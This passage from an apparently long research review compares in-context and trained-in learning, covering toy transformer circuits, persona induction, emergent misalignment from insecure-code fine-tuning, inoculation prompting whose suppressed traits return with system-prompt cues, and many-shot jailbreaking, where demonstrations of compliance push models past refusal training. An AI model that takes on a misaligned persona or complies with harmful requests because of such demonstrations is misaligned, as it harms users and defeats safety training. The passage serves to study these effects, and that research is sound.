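L = [(1 − abc)² + μ] (1 − dbc)² + αa²d²

Here a stands for layer 1's role in in-context learning, d for its role in the memory-based strategy, and b and c for the shared parts in layer 2. Both μ and α are 0.1. If a, b, c and d are all 0, the loss is 1.1. Setting a, b and c to 1 lowers it to 0.1, and setting b, c and d to 1 with a at 0 lowers it to 0. Learning b and c therefore helps both strategies, but the last term penalizes having a and d at once. In the simulation, d was a longer list than the others, so it took longer to learn. In-context learning appeared first, and the memory-based strategy later replaced it.

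If μ were 0, switching would have no benefit. To approximate this in the real network, the researchers made the matching image in the context identical to the query, instead of using another drawing of the same character. In-context learning then persisted, and it showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer model with MLPs either. This successful prediction is a reason to have some confidence in the simple model, even though it leaves out most of the network.

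*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) offers a competing explanation that doesn't involve a second strategy. It argues that, for models trained on a finite set of tasks, the generalizing solution is approximately the memorizing one with its more complex terms left out. A model would then generalize early in training because it had not yet fully fit the training tasks. This explanation may be right for the tasks the paper covers, but it is harder to apply to the Omniglot network, where the heads in layer 1 changed what they attended to.

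### Recognizing a source or counting from scratch

In the Omniglot network, the two strategies shared the second layer and differed in the first. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found the reverse in a different task. They used sequences of ten symbols, in which each symbol's probability depended only on the previous symbol. A table of these probabilities is called a Markov chain. They drew K tables at random and generated each training sequence from one of them.

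A model can predict the next symbol well either by counting what has followed the current symbol in the prompt or by recognizing which memorized table is in use. Suppose that in one of the tables B follows A 90% of the time, and B has followed A in all five cases so far. A model that counts will give B a probability near 100%, while a model that recognizes the table can give it 90%. Recognition needs less context but fails on a new table. Both methods use the prompt, so the difference between them is close to the distinction Pan and colleagues draw between task learning and task recognition.

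The transformer had two layers, each with an attention part and an MLP. To trace its circuits, the researchers replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average. Under both methods, the first attention layer looked at the previous symbol. The second attention layer then worked as an induction head in the counting model, but in the memorizing model it averaged over the whole sequence:

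φ = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

λ is what the first MLP computes for each pair of neighboring symbols. The average φ works as a task vector that identifies the table, and the second MLP combines it with the current symbol to make the prediction. When the researchers copied φ from a sequence based on one table into a sequence based on another, the model's predictions followed the table that φ came from.

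The number of tables determined which circuit formed. With fewer than about 94, the model went straight to memorizing. The researchers estimate that with more than about 7,000, it would count indefinitely. Between those numbers, it learned to count and later switched to memorizing, so in-context generalization faded here too.

The lower threshold depends on how fast the circuits develop relative to one another. Slowing the induction head's development roughly doubled the threshold, and giving the second MLP the identity of the table in use raised it about tenfold. With 94 tables, some models developed an induction head and others never did, although they differed only in their starting weights. The upper threshold seems to depend on how many tables the network can store and retrieve. In a simplified version, removing one hidden layer from the second MLP lowered this threshold by a factor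 of ten.

With enough different tables in training, and room in φ for about 100 numbers (one for each table entry), the averaging circuit could handle new tables as well as memorized ones without an induction head. Finding this circuit in a model would therefore not show whether the model recognizes a stored task or learns a new one.

### Separate spaces for context and memory

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, returned to the Omniglot task and compared models' internal states. In models good at in-weights learning, the final states for the query image clustered by character. In models good at in-context learning, the states for a single character separated by whether the context had labeled it 0 or 1. Models rarely had both kinds of structure.

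Increasing the image encoder's output from 64 to 512 numbers nearly eliminated in-context learning, even though another layer reduced the output to 64 again before it reached the transformer. More detailed image encodings may have made the context less necessary. This result is compatible with the 2023 finding that wider models retain in-context learning for longer, because that study widened the transformer itself.

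Chen and colleagues suspected that the strategies conflict because one set of states has to represent both the context and the query. They built a model, CoQE, that keeps the two apart and combines them only at the end:

score = ω(examples) · φ(query)

An image network computes φ from the query alone, and a transformer computes ω from the examples. For classification, the model stores one vector ω for each class and replaces it with a newly computed one when that class appears in the context.

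With random noise added to its scores during training, CoQE reached 91.2% on the in-context test and 89.3% on the in-weights test. Without the noise, it reached 55.1% and 99.6%, so separate spaces alone did not preserve in-context learning. With token vectors from Llama 3.2 1B in place of images, CoQE reached 80.1% on the in-context test, compared with 50.0% for an ordinary transformer, and both did well on the in-weights test. With vectors from Llama 3.1 8B, CoQE reached only 65.4% on the in-context test.

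Chen and colleagues also prove that standard softmax attention cannot in general be split into such a product. The proof doesn't show that shared states cause the conflict. Ordinary transformers can acquire both abilities to some degree from data with a skewed distribution, and part of CoQE's advantage may come from its built-in rule for when the context replaces memory.

### Pretrained heads put to a new use

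These experiments produced both strategies in a single course of training, whereas Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) divided training into pretraining and fine-tuning in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*. Their small models learned artificial encyclopedia-style facts, such as a landmark's country and architectural style. They tested the models with prompts like "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon,", where the model has to work out that it should name a country and then recall the right one.

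The main model had two layers with one attention head each, and it learned eight facts about each of 256 subjects. In pretraining, the filler words between a subject and a fact indicated which kind of fact would follow. The model learned the facts but got almost none of the test prompts right. After fine-tuning on test prompts about half of the subjects, it could also answer prompts about the other half. Fine-tuning could not have taught it the facts about that other half, so it must have taught the model a new way to retrieve them.

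A simpler model, with one layer and three heads, showed how. After pretraining, a relation head attended to the word for the kind of fact and promoted every answer of that kind. A subject head attended to the landmark and suppressed every answer that did not belong to it. In an idealized version, their outputs for the country of the Parthenon add up as follows:

| Possible answer | Relation head | Subject head | Total |
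|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Italy | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Doric | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gothic | 0 | −1 | −1 |

After fine-tuning, the subject head did the same job as before. The relation head now attended to the answers in the examples, such as "Canada" and "Italy", and promoted all countries. Vasudeva and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, one or two steps of gradient descent on each of three weight matrices can produce this change. The matrix that stores the facts about each subject does not have to change.

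With other starting weights, the subject head could promote the right answers instead of suppressing the wrong ones. When the one-layer model had learned 2,048 subjects in pretraining, its heads matched the idealized version less well, and it generalized worse after fine-tuning on 32 of them.

Fine-tuning here taught the model to use examples, which is different from storing a rule that works without them. Still, the experiment shows that one head can supply trained-in knowledge both with and without examples in the prompt. The failure before fine-tuning is probably weak evidence about large models. GPT-J could name capitals from examples without such fine-tuning, perhaps because ordinary text contains many lists of pairs, which the artificial pretraining data lacked.

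### From small models to large ones

Because researchers control everything these models learn from, they can prove that in-context and in-weights learning can rely on different circuits, compete for the same layer, or share parts that help both develop. But small differences in the setup determine which of these happens, and the equivalent conditions in large models are mostly unknown.

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, analyzed simplified transformers in which several circuits could solve the same in-context task. The starting weights determined which circuit formed, with sharp boundaries between the outcomes.

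Small models may also lack parts that large ones need. When Gao and Gao trained a small transformer on their label task, it developed the same kinds of heads as the pretrained models. But the gate, which blocks the lookup when no label has repeated, developed only if training penalized unnecessary lookups, as training on ordinary text presumably does.

Chan and colleagues also gave language models prompts with color and shape words as the two features and nonsense words as labels. A model with 1 billion parameters relied on similarity, as the small transformers had, but one with 70 billion partly followed the rule. Size alone does not seem to explain the difference, because enlarging the transformers trained on artificial data had no such effect. The researchers suspect a combination of size and the rule-like structure of language.

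In the small models, the frequency and variety of the training data determined what the network memorized. A large model's training text contains some tasks millions of times and others hardly ever, so it could handle a common rule such as antonyms differently from an arbitrary pairing such as foo and bar, while using some of the same heads for both.

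## Characters and harmful tendencies acquired from prompts and from training

A rule such as "give the opposite" applies only to the inputs it was made for, but a character can also affect answers on other topics. If a model answers questions about money like a swindler, it may also start answering questions about friendship or politics that way, although no example covered those topics. Researchers call such a character a persona, and they call a single tendency, such as flattery or malice, a trait. A user can induce a persona or a trait with a prompt, and a developer can train one in, sometimes by accident.

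If prompting and training change the same internal state, examples in a prompt should be able to cancel a trained-in persona, and training should change the model less when the prompt already supplies the trait. Both predictions are partly right.

### Adding up the evidence for a persona

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) makes the most explicit case for a shared state. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of how a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, would answer questions. Each question asked whether a statement is something the model would say. The persona's answer was yes for half of the statements and no for the rest, so always answering yes would not match the persona. The researchers also steered the model toward or away from each persona.

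They describe the model as weighing two hypotheses: that it should answer as the persona (c), or that it should not (c′). Bayes' rule gives the odds after the examples x:

log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The first term on the right is the model's starting tendency, or prior. The second is the evidence from the examples. Bigelow and colleagues assume that steering with strength m shifts the prior by am, and that N examples add evidence of γN^(1−α), which grows more slowly than N. This gives

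log odds = b + am + γN^(1−α)

where b is the prior without steering. They call the result the model's "belief" in the persona.

Suppose b = −6, a = 2, γ = 2 and α = 0.5. Without steering, four examples bring the log odds to −2, so the model answers as the persona 12% of the time. Nine examples raise that rate to 50%, and sixteen raise it to 88%. Steering with m = 1 moves the 50% point from nine examples to four, and steering with m = −1 moves it to sixteen. A small change in the number of examples or the steering strength can therefore switch the model's behavior suddenly.

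After the researchers fitted the four constants, the formula predicted the model's answers at other steering strengths with an average correlation of 0.98. It predicted the number of examples at the halfway point almost as well (0.97). It also worked when the task was to classify sentences with permuted sentiment labels, so the pattern is not limited to characters.

This is good evidence that the two effects are additive, but they could be additive without sharing an internal state. If examples and steering worked through separate pathways that each pushed the final logits toward the persona's answer, their contributions to the log odds would also add. Steering typically worked in only one or a few layers, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, it had no clear effect. Steering also isn't training, so applying the formula to fine-tuning requires a further assumption.

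### Six harmless facts

Fine-tuning a model on a small set of harmless facts about a person can make it adopt that person's character, an effect called weird generalization. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, tried to produce it with a prompt. They gave Llama 3.3 70B questions and answers from Hitler's biography, such as his birthplace near the German border, without naming him. With about six facts, the model identified as Hitler half of the time, and the share rose with more facts along the S-shaped curve that the belief model predicts.

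The model's answers to unrelated questions also got worse. On five questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, its alignment score from a judge model fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell less, from about 91 to 74.

Berczi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning acts on the same scale by changing the prior. To test whether a prompt could reverse this change, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 of the facts and then filled the prompt with ordinary assistant answers, for instance that an AI has no body and so wears no glasses. After two passes through the training data, the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time, and the assistant answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment. After five passes, it identified as Hitler 99% of the time, and the answers recovered only 14%.

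The belief model can explain most of this difference. A probability of 71% corresponds to log odds of 0.9, and 99% to log odds of 4.6. Bringing the second model back to even odds would therefore take about five times as much evidence, or roughly 26 times as many examples if α were 0.5, as in the example above. So the trained persona could be on the same scale as the prompted one even if a prompt couldn't, in practice, contain enough examples to counter it.

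The first four to eight contrary examples, however, sometimes made the fine-tuned model more likely to identify as Hitler, probably because their question-and-answer format resembled its training data. Berczi and colleagues also trained a model to show the persona only when a pair of formatting tags was present. Contrary examples with the tags lowered the rate at which it identified as Hitler from 60% to 0%, while contrary examples without them raised it to 72%. Describing such a model takes at least two sets of odds, one for tagged prompts and one for untagged prompts. Llama also learned this split from a prompt alone, which mixed tagged biographical facts with untagged assistant answers.

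Putting up to 90 examples in the prompt also produced essentially no change in persona on three datasets from the original work on weird generalization, which consist of German cities, Israeli dishes and names of birds. Berczi and colleagues suspect that a prompt can only select a character that is already well represented in the pretraining data. If so, personas resemble the antonym rule, where examples select a skill the model already has, and fine-tuning can do more than select an existing character.

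### Using prompts to find what training changes

Researchers often study a model's internals with persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which starts with two instructions, one that elicits a trait such as malice and one that suppresses it. The model answers the same questions under both, and a judge model discards responses that are incoherent or do not show the intended behavior. As with other steering vectors, the persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations under the two instructions.

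Although the vector comes from prompts, researchers can also use it to measure how far fine-tuning moves a model's activations along it, or to find training examples likely to cause such a shift. Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on narrow data shifted models broadly along these vectors.

The directions seem to form before any prompting or fine-tuning. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from successive stages of OLMo 3 7B's pretraining. The vector for malice was usable after a fraction of a percent of pretraining. Vectors from early stages still steered the finished assistant, though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their counterparts from the end of pretraining.

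Most work on personas and training concerns emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the user in the training prompts asked for the same insecure code for a security course, which suggests that the implied intention matters more than the code.

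*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether this training uses a state that prompts can also produce. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processed identical responses after two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Because the responses were the same, any difference in the activations had to come from the description of the speaker. For each of four topics, Nadaf condensed these differences into four directions out of 5,120. The resulting subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, where 1 means identical and random subspaces would average 0.0008.

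Nadaf then fine-tuned the model while removing this part of the residual stream at every step. Broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, whereas removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. But when he removed a corresponding part of the weight updates, the rate barely changed (26.6% compared with 26.7%). Training could evidently reach the same kind of internal state by changing other weights. These results support the claim of a shared state more than the claim of shared components.

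An important weakness of the experiment is that removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data. The broad misalignment may therefore have disappeared because the model learned little from the data. The injection result doesn't have this problem, but it is subject to the usual uncertainty about strong steering. All the measurements come from one model.

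The training method may matter too. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning in Qwen2.5-32B. With LoRA, training on insecure code moved the model toward a misalignment persona direction, while training on secure code hardly moved it. Full fine-tuning moved the assistant model slightly away from that direction with either kind of code. Because this shift didn't depend on the kind of code, it looks more like the general drift common to fine-tuning than like a new persona. Evidence from LoRA, which Nadaf's misaligned models also used, may therefore overstate how often training moves a model along a direction found with prompts.

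### A prompt that does some of training's work

The second prediction was that a prompt could reduce how much training needs to change the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a training method in *Inoculation Prompting*. They train on examples that include an instruction to show an unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when the model is in use.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish without capitals. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including one of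 insecure code, although the models still learned the narrow behavior in each dataset.

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. Suppose the model has to choose between a harmless answer and a malicious one, and the training data contains the malicious one. If p is the probability of the malicious answer, the loss is −log p, which falls at a rate of 1 − p as the log odds rise. That rate is 0.98 when p = 0.02, but only 0.1 if an instruction raises p to 0.9, so training pushes about a tenth as hard. In the belief model's terms, the prompt has already supplied most of the evidence that the weights would otherwise have to supply.

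The wording of the instruction matters, as this explanation requires. An instruction that described the flaw in the code worked, but a very similar one that omitted the flaw did not. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first trained a model to associate "Alice" with answering in capitals. Only after this training could an instruction that relied on the association inoculate the model against capitals. What the model had already learned in its weights thus determined what the prompt could do in later training.

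However, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such instructions often fail to make an untrained model show the harmful trait, perhaps because it refuses. This is a problem for the explanation but does not refute it, because an instruction could raise the probability of a malicious answer from 0.01% to 1% without any such answer appearing in a small sample. The first training updates would then be almost as strong as without the instruction, but less total change would be needed.

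### Traits that return with a cue

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that inoculated models still learn the trait in their weights, but often tie it to a cue. This suggests that the instruction does not simply replace changes to the weights. They inoculated GPT-4.1 against insecure code with the instruction about a malicious assistant. The model then seemed well behaved without a system prompt, but gave misaligned answers when it had a harmless system prompt such as "You are a direct, honest assistant". These prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

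An experiment with the Hitler facts showed the same thing more clearly. Without inoculation, fine-tuned models identified as Hitler 31% of the time when the question had the format of the training data. The researchers trained ten models with the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This suppressed the persona in nine of them when there was no system prompt, but those nine identified as Hitler nearly 100% of the time when the instruction was restored. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back at substantial rates. A different inoculation instruction left a much narrower trigger.

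Training a model on its own responses, which should already be unsurprising to it, reduced the problem but did not solve it. In a test with deliberately false trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of questions with the inoculation instruction present, compared with 21.6% when it had been trained on another model's responses. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), typing the trait's name after an earlier form of inoculation brought back misalignment in 12 to 32% of answers. Replacing the name with a specially trained token that users can't type reduced this to at most 8%. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) notes that wanted traits can also become tied to the training prompt.

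The cues work partly through the internal state they produce. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, inoculated two Qwen2.5 models against harmful advice. The smaller one, with 7 billion parameters, gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation instruction. For many other prompts, the researchers compared the state just before the answer with the average state on the training examples. The closer the two were, the more misaligned the answers tended to be:

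| Trait and model | Correlation with similarity of states | Correlation with similarity of texts |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

This suggests that a prompt can bring back a trained trait by putting the model into a state like the one in which it learned the trait. But Kwon and colleagues did not alter the states directly, so the similarity may accompany the trait's return without causing it.

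A trait seems to stay more closely tied to its training prompt when that prompt is more unusual. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models on four behaviors, such as flattery and mentioning goblins, each under one of 15 system prompts. They measured how much more often a model showed the behavior under its training prompt than under others. This difference was larger when the training prompt had put the original model into a state further from its default, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

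They then replaced some of each fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's. Behaviors confined to one prompt depended more on activations at the system prompt, while those that spread to other prompts depended more on activations at the tokens that open every assistant answer. Trained-in behavior can therefore rely on what the model computes from its prompt, as in-context learning does. When the researchers first trained a model to respond to a playful prompt as it would by default, behaviors later trained under that prompt spread further. The difference in flattery between the training prompt and other prompts fell from 26 to 5.6 percentage points.

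### Playing a part or changing what counts as true

The comparison so far has assumed that a model whose prompt leads it to answer like Hitler has acquired the same thing as a model trained to do so. A reader of Berczi and colleagues' post questioned this after trying a similar prompt with 15 facts. Some of Llama 3.3 70B's answers included a remark that the user seemed to be assembling a profile of someone. The reader suspected that the model was following an implied instruction to play a part rather than selecting a new persona.

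Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen such answers too and that persona induction from examples is "largely role-play". They still count it as persona induction because many models take on the character's typical behavior. Their early experiments suggest that fine-tuned personas involve less role-play. This is a significant concession, because if the prompted model represents a part that the user wants it to play, while the fine-tuned model represents the character as its own, their similar answers come from different internal states.

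*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested for such a difference. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B the personas of 15 people from the past and used statements that each person would have believed but that are false today, such as that the aether transmits light. They scored each statement with a linear probe trained to separate true from false statements by the model's activations. They scaled the scores so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also had the model assert a false claim, then tested whether it would defend the claim when challenged and draw conclusions from it.

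System prompts and biographical examples changed what the model said but hardly moved these scores. The methods that change the weights gave very different results:

| Training | Shift in truth score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad advice (emergent misalignment) | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

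Open Character Training, a longer procedure, trains a model on a written description of a character and then on the character's reflections about itself. After the simpler persona training, the model identified as the character 98% of the time but usually gave up the character's false beliefs when challenged, often while staying in character.

Ordinary persona fine-tuning changes the weights, yet by these measures it resembles a prompt more than emergent misalignment. A change to the weights therefore does not by itself explain the difference. This also complicates Berczi and colleagues' suggestion that fine-tuned personas are less of an act, although Sturgeon and colleagues used different training data. Their fine-tuned models also had a system prompt naming the character during the tests, which may have encouraged role-play.

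The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The 0.28 figure comes from statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities, the category that moved the most, while the persona figures come from beliefs of the character's era. Scores for neutral statements hardly moved after emergent misalignment. The probe may also respond to how plausible or familiar a statement is. Still, a statement's score weakly predicted whether a persona model would defend it (r = 0.21), and models trained on bad advice moved further even when the researchers matched the amount of persona training. They did not try to produce misalignment with examples of bad advice in a prompt, so other prompts might move the truth scores more than the biographical ones did.

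### How far the harm spreads

Researchers can also compare the two routes by which new questions they affect. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each test question lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, harm after fine-tuning fell with distance, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Emergent misalignment is broad, but strongest on questions the model represents as similar to the fine-tuning data.

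The researchers then compared fine-tuning on insecure code with two ways of prompting the original models, using a different set of questions:

| Method | Qwen3.5 27B | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Olmo 3.1 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −0.86 | −0.64 | −0.65 | −0.84 | −0.75 |
| Instruction to be evil | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.66 | +0.69 | −0.08 |
| Eight harmful examples | +0.23 | −0.01 | +0.77 | +0.72 | +0.43 |

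Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a persona induced by a prompt. But their comparison has a serious flaw, because the eight examples in the prompt were harmful answers to open-ended questions, while the researchers apparently still measured distance from insecure code. If a prompt's influence also fades with distance from its examples, harm should be greatest on open-ended questions, many of which are far from code. Harm would then correlate positively with distance from the code even if it spread in the same way from prompting and from training. A fair test would put the same examples in the prompt and in the training data, and measure distance from those examples in both cases.

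The averages also hide large differences between models. In Olmo, the instruction to be evil gave about the same correlation as fine-tuning. Still, the results rule out the idea that insecure code switches on an evil persona that answers every question alike.

Steering doesn't fully reproduce the way trained traits spread either. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on unsafe medical advice and tested them on other topics. Training only the last three layers generally caused less unsafe advice on those topics than training only the first three, even when the rates of unsafe medical answers were similar. When the researchers added a vector for unsafe advice at different depths, the spread to other topics didn't steadily decline in later layers. Even if fine-tuning and steering both raise the odds of a persona, the formula's single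 number for that persona leaves out where in the network the change happens.

### Similar directions and what they prove

Many claims about shared personas rest on cosine similarity between a direction from prompts and one from a fine-tuned model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), for example, identified a feature that dominated emergent misalignment in a Qwen2.5 model trained on risky financial advice. Its cosine with a toxic persona direction was 0.171, the highest of any feature in the analysis. That is well above chance, but the overlap makes up only 3% of the feature's squared length. The feature's cosine with a refusal persona was 0.175, so its similarity to the toxic persona isn't evidence of a specific link to toxicity.

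A baseline makes such figures easier to interpret. Nadaf found that directions from separately trained misaligned models had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for his empirical baseline. However, those models had all trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or sports. Li and colleagues also found similar directions for medical and financial advice, with an average cosine of 0.77 in Olmo, but the average between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04.

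Removing the medical model's own misalignment direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised the rate to 15.3%. This is compatible with Nadaf's finding that code shares a persona subspace with other topics, because he derived that subspace by varying the description of the speaker and keeping the responses identical. Li and colleagues took their directions from models trained on different kinds of data, so the directions could also reflect the format of that data. When they trained a model on the same medical advice rewritten as code, its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.46 with the original. A prompted persona and a trained one could differ by that much just because one came from conversation and the other from code.

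## Whether safety training restrains what a model learns from its prompt

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but a prompt can contain examples of an assistant that answers them. Knowing whether the harmful behavior uses parts of the model that training changed is not enough to predict whether training will restrain it.

Training and the prompt could both act on a single number inside the model, the log odds of complying, much as the belief model of personas proposes. If training lowers this number by 6 and the examples in the prompt raise it by 8, the model will probably comply, even though both act on the same number. Training can also outweigh the prompt. Contrary examples in a prompt undid most of the harm from a lightly trained persona but little of the harm from a heavily trained one.

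Safety training plausibly does not change the attention heads that retrieve answers from examples, since the heads that look up arbitrary labels remained after instruction tuning. These heads may make a harmful answer more likely, but later layers can still detect that the request is harmful and raise the logit of a word that opens a refusal. The model then refuses, even though in-context learning has worked as usual.

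To find out whether training restrains a model, researchers therefore have to measure how often it complies as the number of examples grows.

### A lower starting point or a smaller effect per example

Let P be the probability that a model complies with a harmful request after N examples of compliance. A simple description is

logit P = a + b ln(N + 1)

where logit P is the log odds, ln[P/(1 − P)]. Without examples, the last term is zero, so a is the model's starting tendency to comply. The constant b sets how strongly the examples affect it. Training could lower either one, with very different results. The model reaches even odds when N + 1 = e^(−a/b), which gives these values for some invented cases:

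| Starting tendency a | Effect of examples b | Compliance without examples | N + 1 at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 12% | 7.4 |
| −6 | 1 | 0.25% | 403 |
| −2 | 0.5 | 12% | 55 |
| −2 | 0 | 12% | never |

Lowering a from −2 to −6 makes the model much safer in ordinary use, but a long enough prompt still overcomes the training. When b is zero, the number of examples makes no difference. A safety test without examples measures only a, so it would give the same result for the first, third and fourth cases.

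*Many Shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) found that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning lowered a model's starting tendency to give harmful answers but did not reduce the effect of adding more examples to the prompt.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, reached a similar conclusion with a different formula. They treat the model as weighing two tasks, and their law implies that the log odds after n examples are

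ln(ρ₊/ρ₋) + Kn ln(P₊/P₋)

Here ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the prior probabilities of the two tasks, P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of an example under each, and K measures how efficiently the model learns from examples. Training could change the priors or what the model has learned about each task.

Arora and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from five random processes, then fine-tuned them on only one to see whether this changed the models' priors over the processes or their knowledge of them. Small amounts of supervised fine-tuning strongly changed the priors but not the models' knowledge of the other processes, so examples in the prompt could bring the suppressed behavior back. Larger models needed more fine-tuning to suppress it. DPO affected the models' knowledge more, including their knowledge of the process they were being trained to favor.

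They also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The tuned version had a lower prior for unsafe behavior, but with enough examples its estimated probability of the unsafe task still approached one. This is consistent with the idea that instruction tuning changes which task the model expects and leaves its ability to learn the task intact. However, formulas with no Bayesian interpretation fit the data about equally well, so the fit doesn't show that the model computes anything like these priors.

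The two effects are also harder to separate than the formulas suggest. Suppose training makes each example count half as much, so that the model responds to N examples as it used to respond to N/2. Since

b ln(N/2) = b ln N − 0.69b

a researcher who fits the logarithmic formula to long prompts would find a lower a and an unchanged b. In Arora and colleagues' formula, where the evidence grows in proportion to n, the same change would appear as a smaller slope. An unchanged b therefore doesn't prove that each example has kept its full influence. Measurements with no examples, or only a few, are needed to tell the difference.

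### Harmless examples of an obliging assistant

Both formulas depend on the number of examples but not on their content. A model that sees an example of an assistant answering a harmful request could learn to answer harmful requests or, more generally, to answer whatever the user asks. If models learn the general rule, an ordinary exchange about cooking should also make them more likely to comply with a harmful request.

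Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested this in four models. They used a mix of benign demonstrations, in which an assistant helps with a harmless request, and harmful demonstrations, in which it helps with a harmful one. They tested the models on 1,404 new harmful requests, each with two random selections of demonstrations, and used a separate model to classify the answers as refusals or compliance.

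With the total number of demonstrations held constant, compliance in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B generally rose with the share of harmful demonstrations. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, complied at a low rate throughout, but the mixture still made a statistically significant difference when the prompt contained many demonstrations.

Dai and Patel then held the number of harmful demonstrations constant and varied the benign ones. They fitted an extended version of the logarithmic formula:

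logit P = β₀ + β₁ ln(N_h + 1) + β₂ ln(N_b + 1)

N_h and N_b are the numbers of harmful and benign demonstrations. If β₂ is positive, benign demonstrations make the model more likely to comply with a harmful request, and if it is negative, they make it less likely. The last column converts each coefficient into the effect of 31 benign demonstrations on the odds of compliance:

| Model | β₂ | Odds multiplied by |
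|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.201 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.178 | 0.54 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, finished model | −0.012 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | 1.12 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, after supervised fine-tuning | +0.092 | 1.38 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, after DPO | −0.011 (not significant) | 0.96 |

In Gemma and Llama, ordinary helpful exchanges made refusal more likely, although most had nothing to do with safety. Dai and Patel suggest that these exchanges reinforce the character of a helpful and harmless assistant. A simpler possibility is that the benign text competes with the harmful demonstrations for attention. Adding an equal amount of irrelevant text would help distinguish these explanations. But competition for attention can't fully explain the effect, because benign demonstrations did not have it in the other two models.

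The OLMo results are the most informative about training because OLMo's developers released the model after each stage. After supervised fine-tuning, benign demonstrations raised compliance with harmful requests, as if the model had partly learned to "answer whatever the user asks". After DPO, this effect was no longer detectable. A final stage of reinforcement learning lowered compliance overall but left β₂ about the same.

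DPO may have this effect because it compares two answers to the same request. It can directly penalize a helpful answer to a harmful request, whereas supervised fine-tuning only makes good answers more likely. But these results come from one model family, and the training stages may also differ in their data. The coefficient β₂ measures only the effect of benign demonstrations, so the results don't show whether DPO made the model less sensitive to harmful ones.

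In the three susceptible models, the most recent demonstrations had the most influence, an effect of order that neither formula takes into account.

### Refusing in the format of the examples

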